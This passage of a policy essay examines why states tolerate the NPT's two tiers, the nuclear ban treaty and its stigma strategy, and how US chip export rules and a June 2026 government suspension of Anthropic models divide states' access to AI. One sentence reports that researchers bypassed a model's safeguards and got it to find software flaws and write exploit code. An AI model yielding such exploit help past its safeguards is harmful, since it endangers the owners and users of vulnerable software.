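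There is no evidence that resentment of the NPT's inequality leads states to leave, because no country has withdrawn, or seriously prepared to, while it was not under threat and given inequality as its reason. North Korea left while it was hiding a weapons programme and in open confrontation with the United States, and Iran's parliament took up withdrawal after Iran had been bombed. Two academics, Joelien Pretorius and Tom Sauer, have argued that non-nuclear-weapon states should consider withdrawing to press for disarmament, but so far no government has taken their advice.

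### Why resentful states stay

One explanation is that states join the NPT because their neighbours do, whatever the five nuclear-weapon states decide about their own arsenals. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier 2008) treats the spread of nuclear weapons as a large number of local rivalries. Each rival would like to be the only one with the bomb, but if both build it, both pay for an arms race and neither gains an advantage. A treaty that stops both leaves them better off. Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, reasoned this way in 1963 when he told the Americans that Sweden could develop nuclear weapons fairly quickly and did not want to, but that its decision would depend on whether West Germany got them.

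Disarmament by the five plays no part in this account. Verdier leaves Article VI out of his model, remarking that the superpowers never delivered on it. Kaplow (2014) proposes a related theory and tests it statistically on the nuclear regime. He argues that states comply in exchange for similar restraint by others, and use the regime's track record to judge whether they will get it. If he is right, a few undetected cheats would do more harm than another decade without disarmament.

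Mutual restraint was not enough to persuade every country, and a second explanation is that the superpowers used pressure and inducements. Verdier's model combines the two. Let *z* be what a state would gain over its rival by being the only one armed, *c* the cost of building the weapons, *a* the reward for joining the treaty and *d* the penalty for staying out. If the rival has joined, the state gets *a* by joining too and *z* − *c* − *d* by arming, so it joins if *a* + *c* + *d* is at least as large as *z*. For countries with a small *z*, such as Mexico, Peru and Senegal, the treaty's own terms were enough. Countries with a larger *z* needed something extra from Washington or Moscow, usually protection and sometimes a threat. For India, Pakistan and Israel, *z* was so large that winning them over would have taken more than the superpowers thought worthwhile.

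In the 1970s, Canada and the United States used nuclear exports to press other states to ratify the NPT. After India's test in 1974, Canada told Italy that it would get no more uranium, and South Korea that it would get no reactor, until they ratified. The United States let Italy and Japan believe that their supplies of nuclear fuel were also at risk. Italy and South Korea ratified in 1975 and Japan in 1976 (Smetana and O'Mahoney 2021, *NPT as an antifragile system*).

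Verdier treats the nuclear powers as a single player. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, ask why two enemies would act together. They argue that the United States and the Soviet Union had each seen a new nuclear power disrupt its alliances, and agreed to prevent this from happening again. According to a review forum by Maddux and Macdonald (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, collusion let each superpower share the burden of enforcement and ensure that the other did not exploit its restraint. Coe and Vaynman find support for this in data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or comply with it. In the same forum, the historian Leopoldo Nuti objects that they neglect the wider Cold War. He gives more weight to Soviet fears of a nuclear-armed West Germany and to the arrival of strategic parity, which forced both sides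 to stabilise Europe.

Grievances can matter under the collusion theory, though it is often taken to mean that they don't. Coe and Vaynman say that the superpowers were able to coerce a few states only because most complied voluntarily. If resentment made many more countries reluctant, coercion would become harder with each one.

Rebecca Davis Gibbons, an American political scientist, gives the central role to the United States alone, writing in *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022) that "the regime needed the United States to become widespread". She studied American efforts to get Japan, Indonesia, Egypt and Cuba into the treaty, to win votes for its permanent extension in 1995, and to promote stronger inspections afterwards. American officials began with ordinary diplomatic requests, then moved to personal appeals by senior leaders, rewards and finally coercion. The closer a country's ties to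 the United States, the less effort persuasion took. In her reply to critics in *Roundtable Review 15-35* (Craig, Amadae and colleagues, 2024), she says she found "little evidence" that disarmament promises by the five nuclear-weapon states had led to greater adherence.

Gibbons looked for the effect that the linkage hypothesis predicts, so her finding deserves considerable weight. Still, reviewers in the roundtable raise serious doubts. Michal Onderco notes that most of her documents come from American archives, which record American actions better than events in Jakarta or Cairo. Sauer thinks American influence clearly worked in seven of the book's eleven episodes. It failed with Indonesia and Egypt in 1995 and with Egypt again over inspections, and he finds the evidence on Cuba doubtful. Nicholas Miller thinks she understates coercion, because a request from an American president carries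 an implied threat. Gibbons largely concedes this. If Miller is right, some states joined despite their resentment, so their signatures do not show that they were satisfied.

### The Additional Protocol

States' refusals to accept stronger inspections are better evidence for the linkage hypothesis. Until the 1990s, IAEA inspectors in practice checked only the nuclear material that a government had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq, a party to the NPT, had run a secret weapons programme costing billions of dollars. In 1997 the agency adopted a model Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement. A state that accepts it must report on its whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines and research that uses no nuclear material, and admit inspectors at short notice. The inspectors may swab surfaces for traces of undeclared work.

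Smetana and O'Mahoney report that by the end of 2020 the protocol was in force in 136 states and 14 more had signed it. Brazil, Argentina and Egypt were the most important states that had not signed. In its 2008 National Defence Strategy, Brazil ruled out any addition to the NPT's restrictions until the nuclear powers had made progress on their own disarmament. Tannenwald quotes a Brazilian delegate telling a preparatory meeting in April 2013 that a review should be judged by whether it reduces "the basic asymmetry inherent in the NPT". She considers the evidence "strong" that governments reject such measures because they find them unfair, not because they expect the measures to fail.

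Brazil had other reasons to refuse the protocol too. It enriches uranium with centrifuges of its own design, and in 2004 it put up screens to hide them from inspectors. It is also developing a nuclear-powered submarine. Brazil and Argentina have inspected each other's nuclear plants through a joint agency since 1991, and they say this already provides the reassurance the protocol is meant to give. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to accept the joint agency as a substitute for the time being, so the two countries lost little trade by refusing the protocol. Egypt objects, as it does with the CWC, to Israel's position outside the NPT.

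Mexico, South Africa, Ireland and New Zealand complain about the five nuclear-weapon states at least as loudly as Brazil does, and all of them have accepted the Additional Protocol. So resentment alone does not produce a refusal. Resentment seems to matter when a government also has another reason to refuse, such as a centrifuge design to protect or an unsettled quarrel with a neighbour. A real concession on disarmament by the five would be a better test, because Brazil would then have to decide whether to accept the protocol. They haven't made one, so nobody knows whether Brazil means what it says.

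Grievances have also stiffened resistance to limits on enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, either of which can yield material for a bomb. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates promised the United States to do neither, and American officials hoped that others would follow. Argentina instead announced that it would reopen an enrichment plant, and its president, Cristina Kirchner, said the country was recovering a right that it should never have given up. South Korea objected that the United States let Japan enrich and reprocess but did not let South Korea do so, though both were close allies without nuclear weapons. A leading Seoul newspaper called the American negotiator the "non-proliferation Taliban", and talks on a new nuclear agreement stalled over the issue in 2013. In November 2025 the United States said it would support South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes.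 This inequality between two states without nuclear weapons had produced more friction, and a larger concession, than most complaints about the five states that the NPT recognizes as nuclear powers.

### Enforcement and blocked decisions

Tannenwald's most serious charge is that the nuclear powers cannot get other states to care enough about cheating by Iran and North Korea. Votes on Iran offer one way to check this. In February 2006 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council by 27 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. Brazil and Egypt voted in favour, although Egypt first obtained a reference to a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In June 2010 the Security Council adopted new sanctions on Iran by 12 votes to 2, with Brazil and Turkey opposed. They had just negotiated a deal with Tehran that the sanctions pushed aside, which explains their votes better than the state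 of the great powers' arsenals does. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found against Iran by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions.

These votes suggest that support for enforcement has shrunk, but no resentful majority has yet prevented it. The abstainers in 2025 may also have feared that a finding against Iran would be used to justify an attack, and one began the next day. Any decline still matters, because Uppsala University (2026) cites research which found that international norms decay when states challenge them and nobody punishes the violators. Open dissent may therefore do less damage than indifference to another state's violation.

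Blocking is the easiest kind of resistance to see, because it happens in public and governments usually give their reasons. The Arab states bargained over the treaty's 1995 extension and won a concession. In April 2013 Egypt's delegation walked out of a preparatory meeting because a promised conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction had not taken place. Its ambassador said Egypt could not keep attending meetings whose decisions nobody carried out. Neither action stopped the treaty from working.

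Pakistan, which is outside the NPT, has done more lasting damage. It has prevented the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, from starting talks on a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, and it cites India's 2008 exemption as a reason. Unequal treatment did provoke Pakistan, but Pakistan also gains from every year of delay because it has less fissile material than it wants. At the last three NPT review conferences, the states with most cause for resentment were not the ones that broke consensus. *Is the NPT Unraveling?* (2020), by Miriam Barnum and James Lo, analyses the text of governments' statements at review conferences and disputes the common view that the treaty is unraveling, but it was written before the conferences of 2022 and 2026 failed.

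### Can a challenge strengthen the treaty?

Smetana and O'Mahoney argue that the regime is largely "antifragile", a term for systems that improve under some stress, as muscles do. When a state breaks a rule, the others condemn it, draw closer together, clarify the rule and write new ones. India's 1974 test led to much stricter American export laws as well as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The discovery of Iraq's programme led to the Additional Protocol. The treaty also gained members in the years after each case.

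This is a good answer to people who have been predicting the NPT's collapse since the 1970s. But we can't learn much about resentment from it, because both cases are violations by countries without great influence, and neither is a complaint about the five nuclear-weapon states. Smetana and O'Mahoney say the theory may not hold if a core member turned against the treaty, if violations became frequent or if other states stopped punishing them. The new rules adopted after 1974 and 1991 also fell almost entirely on states without nuclear weapons, so they repaired the regime by widening the gap between its tiers. Brazil refuses to accept any more of these duties.

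### The argument from justice

Tannenwald argues that the NPT's inequality was tolerable as long as it had a principled basis, which was that it was temporary. States accepted what looked like a plan for a disarmed world, but came to see the treaty as a way of managing the existing world for the benefit of the five nuclear-weapon states. She distinguishes unfair procedures, such as inspections that fall mainly on one side, from an unfair distribution of security and technology. In her view, this sense of injustice shapes what governments take their interests to be, so interests and fairness cannot simply be compared as separate motives to see which is stronger.

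The German political scientist Harald Müller looks to psychology to explain the grievance. In *Justice and the Nonproliferation Regime* (2019), he starts from the ultimatum game, an experiment in which one player proposes how to split some money with another. If the second player accepts, both get their shares, and if not, neither gets anything. A purely selfish player would accept any amount, but many people turn down a small share to punish an unfair offer. If diplomats and voters react the same way, a state might reject an agreement that would leave it better off.

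Whether governments behave like this is uncertain. *What's Fair in International Politics*, which reports a national survey of Americans, found that ideas of fairness affect people's views on foreign policy, but that some want everyone to be treated equally while others care more that each country contributes its share. The survey was not about nuclear weapons. Stakes matter as well. Steffen Andersen and colleagues ran ultimatum games in poor villages in north-eastern India for *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), and found that players almost never refused a low offer once the sum was worth many months' wages. This suggests that, for most states, the accounts based on interest may be right about very high-stakes decisions, such as leaving the NPT, and those based on justice may be right about lower-stakes ones, such as signing a protocol.

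### A worked example

The figures below are invented to illustrate this point. They describe a state with a modest nuclear industry and neighbours that have no nuclear weapons. The state decides separately whether to stay in the NPT and whether to accept a burdensome new inspection duty.

| | Staying in the NPT | Accepting the new inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' restraint | +50 | +2 |
| Peaceful technology and trade | +10 | +1 |
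| Weapons option given up | −25 | 0 |
| Expense and lost secrets | 0 | −2 |
| Loss of status, or resentment | −10 | −3 |
| Total | +25 | −2 |

The state stays in the treaty and refuses the inspections. Without resentment, the totals would be +35 and +1, and it would agree to both. Resentment lowers the first total by more than three times as much as the second, yet changes only the second decision. Resentment in the first decision would have to rise from 10 to more than 35 for the state to leave the treaty, while just over 1 in the second is enough for it to refuse the inspections.

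The result depends mostly on the top row. The state's neighbours might build weapons if it left the NPT, so staying in preserves a benefit worth 50. But they have already accepted the new inspections and would keep them even if this state refused, so its own acceptance adds only 2. If a neighbour already had the bomb and would keep it regardless, the 50 would fall to zero and membership would total −25, or −15 without any resentment. India's position in 1968 was something like this, so its complaints about discrimination, however sincere, may not have decided whether it joined.

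Either of two changes would persuade the state to accept the inspections. The five could accept a comparable duty or take a convincing step towards disarmament, which might reduce resentment from 3 to 0 and bring the total to +1. Or a powerful supplier could offer trade worth another 3, which would have the same result without any disarmament. The United States has generally preferred the second approach, and according to Gibbons it has usually worked.

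Enforcement may not work as well in future. Bell and colleagues (2023) expect the United States to have more trouble making and keeping non-proliferation deals, and to have to "pay more" for them. The Quincy Institute's January 2026 brief, *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, warns that rivalry between the United States, China and Russia is eroding the cooperation on which enforcement rested. In *Durable Institution Under Fire*, Gibbons and Stephen Herzog count fairness as one of the regime's four essential elements, along with wide membership, adaptability and enforcement. They think competition among several great powers puts the regime at risk.

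This is why Gibbons recommends that the five take disarmament more seriously, although her research found that disarmament had made little difference. Miller asked in the roundtable why it should start to matter now. Gibbons answered that calls for disarmament have grown since the Cold War while American power to override them is declining, and that she finds it hard to imagine members agreeing on new measures without some progress. This is a forecast that the treaty's history so far can't confirm, but a small amount of resentment has already been enough to produce a refusal in this kind of decision.

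## Could a nuclear ban that binds every state replace the two tiers?

Some non-nuclear-weapon states stopped waiting for the five nuclear-weapon states to disarm and wrote a treaty without them. On 7 July 2017, 122 governments adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW). Like the chemical and biological bans, it has no cut-off date and applies the same prohibitions to every party. But no nuclear-armed state has joined, so for now it binds only countries without nuclear weapons. Its supporters hope it will make nuclear weapons so shameful that the states that have them give them up.

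### From the NPT to a ban

The campaign for a nuclear ban grew out of disappointment with the NPT's 2005 review conference. Two years later, doctors' and peace groups founded the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), following the example of the campaign behind the 1997 landmine treaty (Sauer and Reveraert (2018), in *The potential stigmatizing effect*). Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on the effects of a nuclear explosion on people and the environment. At the last of these, Austria launched a pledge to "fill the legal gap" on nuclear weapons, as ICAN's director later recalled (Fihn (2022), in *Address to the opening session of the First Meeting of States Parties*).

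The campaigners also moved their effort from the NPT's review conferences, which decide by consensus, to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In October 2016 five of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against starting negotiations. China, India and Pakistan abstained, and North Korea, which had carried out its fifth nuclear test seven weeks earlier, voted in favour. None of the nine attended the talks. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to attend, and it cast the only vote against the treaty text.

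### What the treaty requires

Under Article 1, reproduced in *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), parties promise never to develop, test, produce, possess, transfer, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. They also may not let another country station them on their territory, or "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty forbids. The ban on having the weapons adds almost nothing for a non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT. The bans on threats, stationing and encouragement are new and would mainly affect countries that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons.

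Article 4 gives a nuclear-armed state two ways to join. It can eliminate its weapons programme before joining and then let inspectors verify that the programme is permanently gone. Or it can join while still armed, but it must then take its weapons off operational status immediately, submit a destruction plan within 60 days and finish destroying them by a fixed deadline. The parties set this deadline at ten years at their first meeting, in 2022, with an extension of up to five years for unexpected difficulties, according to SIPRI. The CWC allowed the same periods. A country that hosts another state's nuclear weapons has 90 days to get them removed.

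The TPNW's inspection rules partly reverse the NPT's. A former nuclear-armed state would have to accept safeguards strong enough to show that it had no undeclared nuclear material anywhere. A party that never had the weapons need only keep the safeguards it already accepts, or conclude a basic agreement if it has none. The TPNW is also harder to leave. Withdrawal takes twelve months, compared with three for the NPT, and a state that is at war at the end of that period remains bound until the war is over.

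By the end of November 2026 the treaty had 75 parties and 26 further signatories, together a majority of the world's countries (allAfrica (2026)). Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa, Austria and Ireland are parties, while Brazil has signed but not ratified. Egypt and Iran, two of the NPT's most persistent critics, voted for the text in 2017 but have not signed it. Sweden, which fought for a stronger Article VI in 1968, also voted for it, then declined to sign and joined NATO in 2024. Many governments that resent the two tiers therefore do not want this alternative.

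### How stigma is supposed to work

ICAN's theory is that a prohibition most states accept will turn nuclear weapons from a sign of status into what the sociologist Erving Goffman called a stigma, "an attribute that is deeply discrediting". ICAN expected this stigma to move nuclear-armed governments, which it never thought would sign just because others had. In a 2017 article that Sauer and Reveraert quote, Beatrice Fihn, then ICAN's director, wrote that stigma can make a weapon "incompatible with the identity a state wishes to hold in the world". The pressure would fall first on allies such as Norway and Japan, democracies whose voters may ask why they depend on something most countries have outlawed. Banks and pension funds would stop investing in the companies that build the weapons, and public opinion would shift inside the nuclear-armed democracies too. Eventually, a government would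 decide that the weapons weren't worth the expense, the damage to its reputation and the quarrels with its allies.

Sauer and Reveraert acknowledge that, in Goffman's account, people feel a stigma only if they share the belief behind it. Nuclear-armed governments, however, are proud of their arsenals. Boris Johnson, then mayor of London, wrote in 2015 that Britain would become "a kind of military capon" without its nuclear submarines.

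A government can also deflect the stigma. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France reject the treaty. Other defenders of nuclear weapons say the weapons serve a higher purpose by keeping the peace. India blames China and Pakistan for its arsenal, and Pakistan blames India. Sauer and Reveraert warn that shaming can backfire. When other European governments shunned Austria in 2000 because a far-right party had joined its government, many Austrians resented the interference and became less favourable to the European Union.

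China has also avoided embarrassment, by agreeing with the campaigners. At the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, President Xi said that nuclear weapons "must be completely banned and thoroughly destroyed", according to *Japan to Skip Nuclear Ban Treaty Review* (Asagiri, 2026). He had used similar words in 2017, and China's arsenal has grown quickly since then.

### Which came first for gas and germs?

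The history of chemical weapons supports the first part of ICAN's theory. By 1969, public disgust had made it harder for the United States to keep its arsenal, more than twenty years before it agreed to destroy its stocks.

The order of the later steps is less encouraging.

| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| First treaty against use | 1925 | 1899, for gas shells | 2017, without any nuclear-armed state |
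| A leading owner decides to disarm | United States, 1969 | United States, 1991, unconditionally | None of the five |
| Total ban opens for signature | 1972 | 1993 | 2017 |
| Leading owners destroy their stocks | United States in the early 1970s; the Soviet Union kept a secret programme | Russia by 2017, United States by 2023 | Not begun |

For both biological and chemical weapons, at least one of the largest owners had decided to give up the weapon before the total ban was ready to sign. The owners also helped write the bans, which is one reason the CWC has detailed rules for destroying stocks. The states that negotiated the TPNW tried to establish the ban first and win over the owners later.

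The landmine treaty is a closer precedent, because its sponsors went ahead without the United States, Russia or China. It still influenced the United States, which announced in 2014 that it would stop using anti-personnel mines outside Korea. The United States dropped that policy in 2020, restored it in 2022 and sent such mines to Ukraine in 2024. Stigma can evidently restrain a government outside a treaty, at least until a war makes the weapon look useful again. And no great power has ever thought that its survival depended on landmines. If the great powers will give up a weapon only after it loses its military value, supporters of a nuclear ban would have to persuade them that nuclear deterrence is not worth having, which is much harder than embarrassing them.

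### What survey experiments show

Researchers have tested public attitudes mostly in the United States. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino found that Americans had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and judged them mainly by their military usefulness.

A newer experiment found much more resistance. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, asked 1,046 American adults in January 2023 to imagine that China and Russia were in conflict with Japan, and to compare ten pairs of possible American strikes on an enemy munitions factory. The researchers randomly varied the country attacked, the weapon, the chance of success (65 or 95 per cent) and the number of deaths, from "some" to "a massive amount". The number of deaths mattered most, but people also had firm preferences among weapons when everything else was equal. They liked cyber attacks best,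 then conventional weapons, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and, last, nuclear weapons. They chose the nuclear strike only 32.7 per cent of the time. Even when the nuclear strike was more likely to succeed, 76 per cent preferred the alternative.

Allison and colleagues think they found more resistance than earlier researchers did partly because they offered several alternatives to a nuclear strike. The ranking is not settled, because the gap between nuclear weapons and the other two was small, and a 2023 study they cite found that Americans disliked chemical weapons more than nuclear ones.

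Still, the result is a problem for one step in ICAN's theory. The United States has accepted total bans on chemical and biological weapons but not on nuclear ones, yet Americans in this survey disliked nuclear weapons most. So people can find a weapon repellent even if their government has not joined a ban on it, and a treaty may add little to that aversion. The survey also asked only about using nuclear weapons, not keeping them.

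In another experiment, reported in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022) showed Americans either official criticism of the TPNW or information about what other people thought of it. Both could turn people against the treaty, and official arguments that it would harm security or was badly designed were the most effective. Neither changed people's existing dislike of nuclear weapons much. Daarstad, Park and Balogh reproduced the main finding from the original data. They also found that women responded more to the criticism about security and men to the criticism about institutions.

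This suggests that a hostile government can win the argument over the treaty without defending the weapons. The researchers did not test whether years of living with a widely accepted ban would change minds, which is what ICAN is counting on. An experiment with a few short messages probably couldn't show that.

### Objections and replies

On the day the treaty was adopted, the United States, Britain and France said, "We do not intend to sign, ratify or ever become party to it." NATO added that a ban without any nuclear-armed state would not reduce arsenals or make anyone safer.

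One of their objections concerns verification. The treaty says a "competent international authority" would oversee disarmament, but does not name one or say how it would count warheads. Delegates were still debating how to establish it at the 2022 meeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *The First TPNW Meeting and the Future of the Nuclear Ban Treaty*. Supporters can fairly reply that nobody can design such inspections without the nuclear-armed states' help, and that Article VI of the NPT provides for none. But neither reply answers Frank Aiken's worry in 1960 that a state might hide a few bombs while everyone else disarmed. Inspectors did verify South Africa's disarmament, but South Africa had built only six bombs.

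Allies worry more about deterrence. Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, told parliament in November 2026 that NATO must keep a credible nuclear deterrent as long as Russia has nuclear weapons (Teige (2026), in *Norway Skips UN Nuclear Ban Talks*). ICAN's theory also depends heavily on voters, campaigners and a free press, which can put far more pressure on the British and French governments than on those of Russia and North Korea, so the same ban could have very unequal effects. The South African ambassador Xolisa Mabhongo, president of the treaty's first review conference, answered that it "defies credibility" to think states can keep nuclear weapons forever and never use them. He may well be right, but Norway still needs a way to deal with Russia in the meantime.

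The third objection is that the TPNW will damage the NPT by dividing its members or giving them an easier treaty to move to. There is little sign of this. No government has left the NPT to join the TPNW, and the TPNW's parties say they are carrying out Article VI. Critics have a stronger objection about safeguards, because the TPNW does not require the Additional Protocol even though its negotiators had a chance to make it standard.

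### The first review conference

The treaty's parties held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. They adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The declaration challenged "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies", as Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reported. The NPT's parties had failed to agree six months earlier, but at this conference the governments that would have objected to the text were not there to block it.

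The conference's most practical decisions were about people harmed by nuclear weapons. In May, BASIC's *Preparing for the First Review Conference* (2026) had called help for victims and the clean-up of contaminated land a key test of the treaty's progress. The conference set up a voluntary assistance scheme but put off creating a trust fund for it. Under Article 7, a party that has used or tested nuclear weapons has a responsibility to help the countries it affected. No such state has joined, so countries like Kazakhstan and Kiribati, where others tested nuclear weapons, must rely on voluntary help.

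More states are attending the treaty's meetings as observers. Perera (2026), in *TPNW First Review Conference 2026*, counted 46, up from the 31 that the Arms Control Association recorded at the previous meeting in 2025. But the American allies that ICAN most wants to influence are becoming less involved. Norway sent observers in 2022 and 2023, and none in 2025 or to the opening of the 2026 conference. No NATO member has joined the treaty, and no country that hosts American nuclear bombs has removed them because of it.

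There is little evidence that the ban treaty has reduced investment in nuclear weapons makers. ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, said in 2018 that it would sell its investments in these companies, but Norway's state fund had begun excluding them more than a decade earlier, so the treaty doesn't fully explain such decisions. Governments pay for nuclear weapons, and in Russia and China they also largely own the manufacturers, so selling shares probably couldn't slow production much.

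Japan, the only country to have suffered nuclear attack, did not even send an observer to the review conference. Asagiri reports that Japan's government is now considering an emergency exception to its long-standing rule against letting nuclear weapons into the country.

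## How is AI already dividing states by capability and access?

The NPT divides states into two tiers through a text that almost every government has accepted. No binding treaty separates countries that may have frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at a given time, from countries that may not. Researchers have proposed non-proliferation treaties for AI, as well as limits that would bind every state. The current division comes from the market, American export rules and the policies of a few companies, and the states it disadvantages have made no commitment to accept it.

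### Who has the models and the chips

Companies train each frontier model on many thousands of specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. The United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, according to a United Nations scientific panel's July 2026 report, cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). All other countries share the remaining tenth.

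Nuclear warheads are about as concentrated, with Russia and the United States owning 86 per cent of them, but the group of leading countries is different. Russia, Britain and France are privileged under the NPT but have no comparable position in AI. American companies make the most powerful models, and the United States and China also have a large share of the leading researchers and investment, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank.

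A country can use AI without being able to build it. Most people use the leading models over the internet, and the company that runs a model can withdraw it at any time. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with enough chips can then run a copy, and no government can recall it. The inequality between countries therefore depends partly on how far these open models lag behind the best ones.

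### Three tiers for chips

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration announced a rule that sorted countries into three groups by their access to advanced AI chips. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, 18 allies, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, were exempt from the restrictions. About 120 countries faced caps, and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could not buy the chips. The caps applied even to Poland, a NATO ally, and to Israel and India, close partners of the United States.

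The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, gave each capped country an allocation of computing power, equivalent for most countries to roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips over three years. The bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* used the vocabulary of the NPT: one aim was to reduce the risks of "unchecked proliferation of the most advanced AI models". A company from a capped country could apply for a separate allowance that did not count against the national cap, but it had to meet American standards for data security, staff and supply chains. The rule also restricted exports of the unpublished weights of some advanced models.

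Exporters never had to comply with most of this, because the Trump administration announced two days before the 15 May 2025 deadline that it was withdrawing the rule. It did so partly because the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Italian officials had objected to the NPT in almost the same words.

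There were domestic reasons for dropping the rule, so we can't conclude that resentment abroad defeated it. In the same announcement, the government complained that the rule would burden American companies. Nvidia and others had lobbied against it, and a new president was undoing his predecessor's policies. The government also promised American technology to "trusted foreign countries" and none to adversaries, so it still meant to choose its customers, but without publishing a ranking of them.

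The administration formally removed most of the 2025 rule only in November 2026, when it issued a narrower replacement. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. They also need one for any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100 chips, a small fraction of the number in a large data centre.

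Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting them in places like Malaysia and Thailand to train their models, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The US government wanted to close this loophole. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) said its rule brings remote access into line with existing controls on shipping chips.

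The licence requirement for the five countries generally exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, as long as the seller reports the transaction. An American company can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. In *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026), CNA asked what this would mean for the region's booming data-centre industry. Ang's *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026) reported the Singapore government's response that the country was a "trusted international business hub" and did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to evade other countries' laws. The government also said it was going over the details with American officials.

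### The cut-off of June 2026

Chip rules work slowly, because a country keeps the chips it already has. An order about the models themselves can take effect within hours.

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of one model, creating two tiers of access. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. Shortly before the release, according to Winter-Levy, the company had promised governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access to Mythos.

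On 12 June, the US government used its export control powers to order Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the executive order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

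The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the same flaws. If so, the order denied foreigners very little that they could not get elsewhere. But most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in playing down the danger. Foreigners also lost access to Mythos, which Anthropic says finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model.

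Washington let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable became available worldwide again the next day, but Mythos was still limited to approved partners. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and report malicious activity, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that he reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions.

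In the same weeks, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the US government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". The director of the CIA, John Ratcliffe, compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over access a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed AI of its own.

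| American measure | Restricted | Favoured | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip rule of January 2025 | About 120 countries with caps; adversaries barred | 18 allies | Withdrawn in May 2025, before most duties applied |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | All foreign nationals | US nationals, though they lost access too | 12 to 30 June 2026 |
| Chip rule of November 2026 | Buyers in five countries; data centres that serve Chinese companies | US companies operating in the five countries | In force since 19 November 2026 |

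The first of these measures favoured Britain, France and Japan, among others, but in June 2026 their citizens lost access on the same terms as China's. The NPT's cut-off date is hard to defend as fair, but every government knows which side it falls on and that no single state can move the date. Access to AI is less predictable, because one government can change who has it by sending a letter.

### Four futures for middle powers

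Winter-Levy argues that the position of the countries behind the United States and China will depend mainly on how fast the best systems improve and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives. Combining fast or slow progress with a large or small gap gives four possible worlds.

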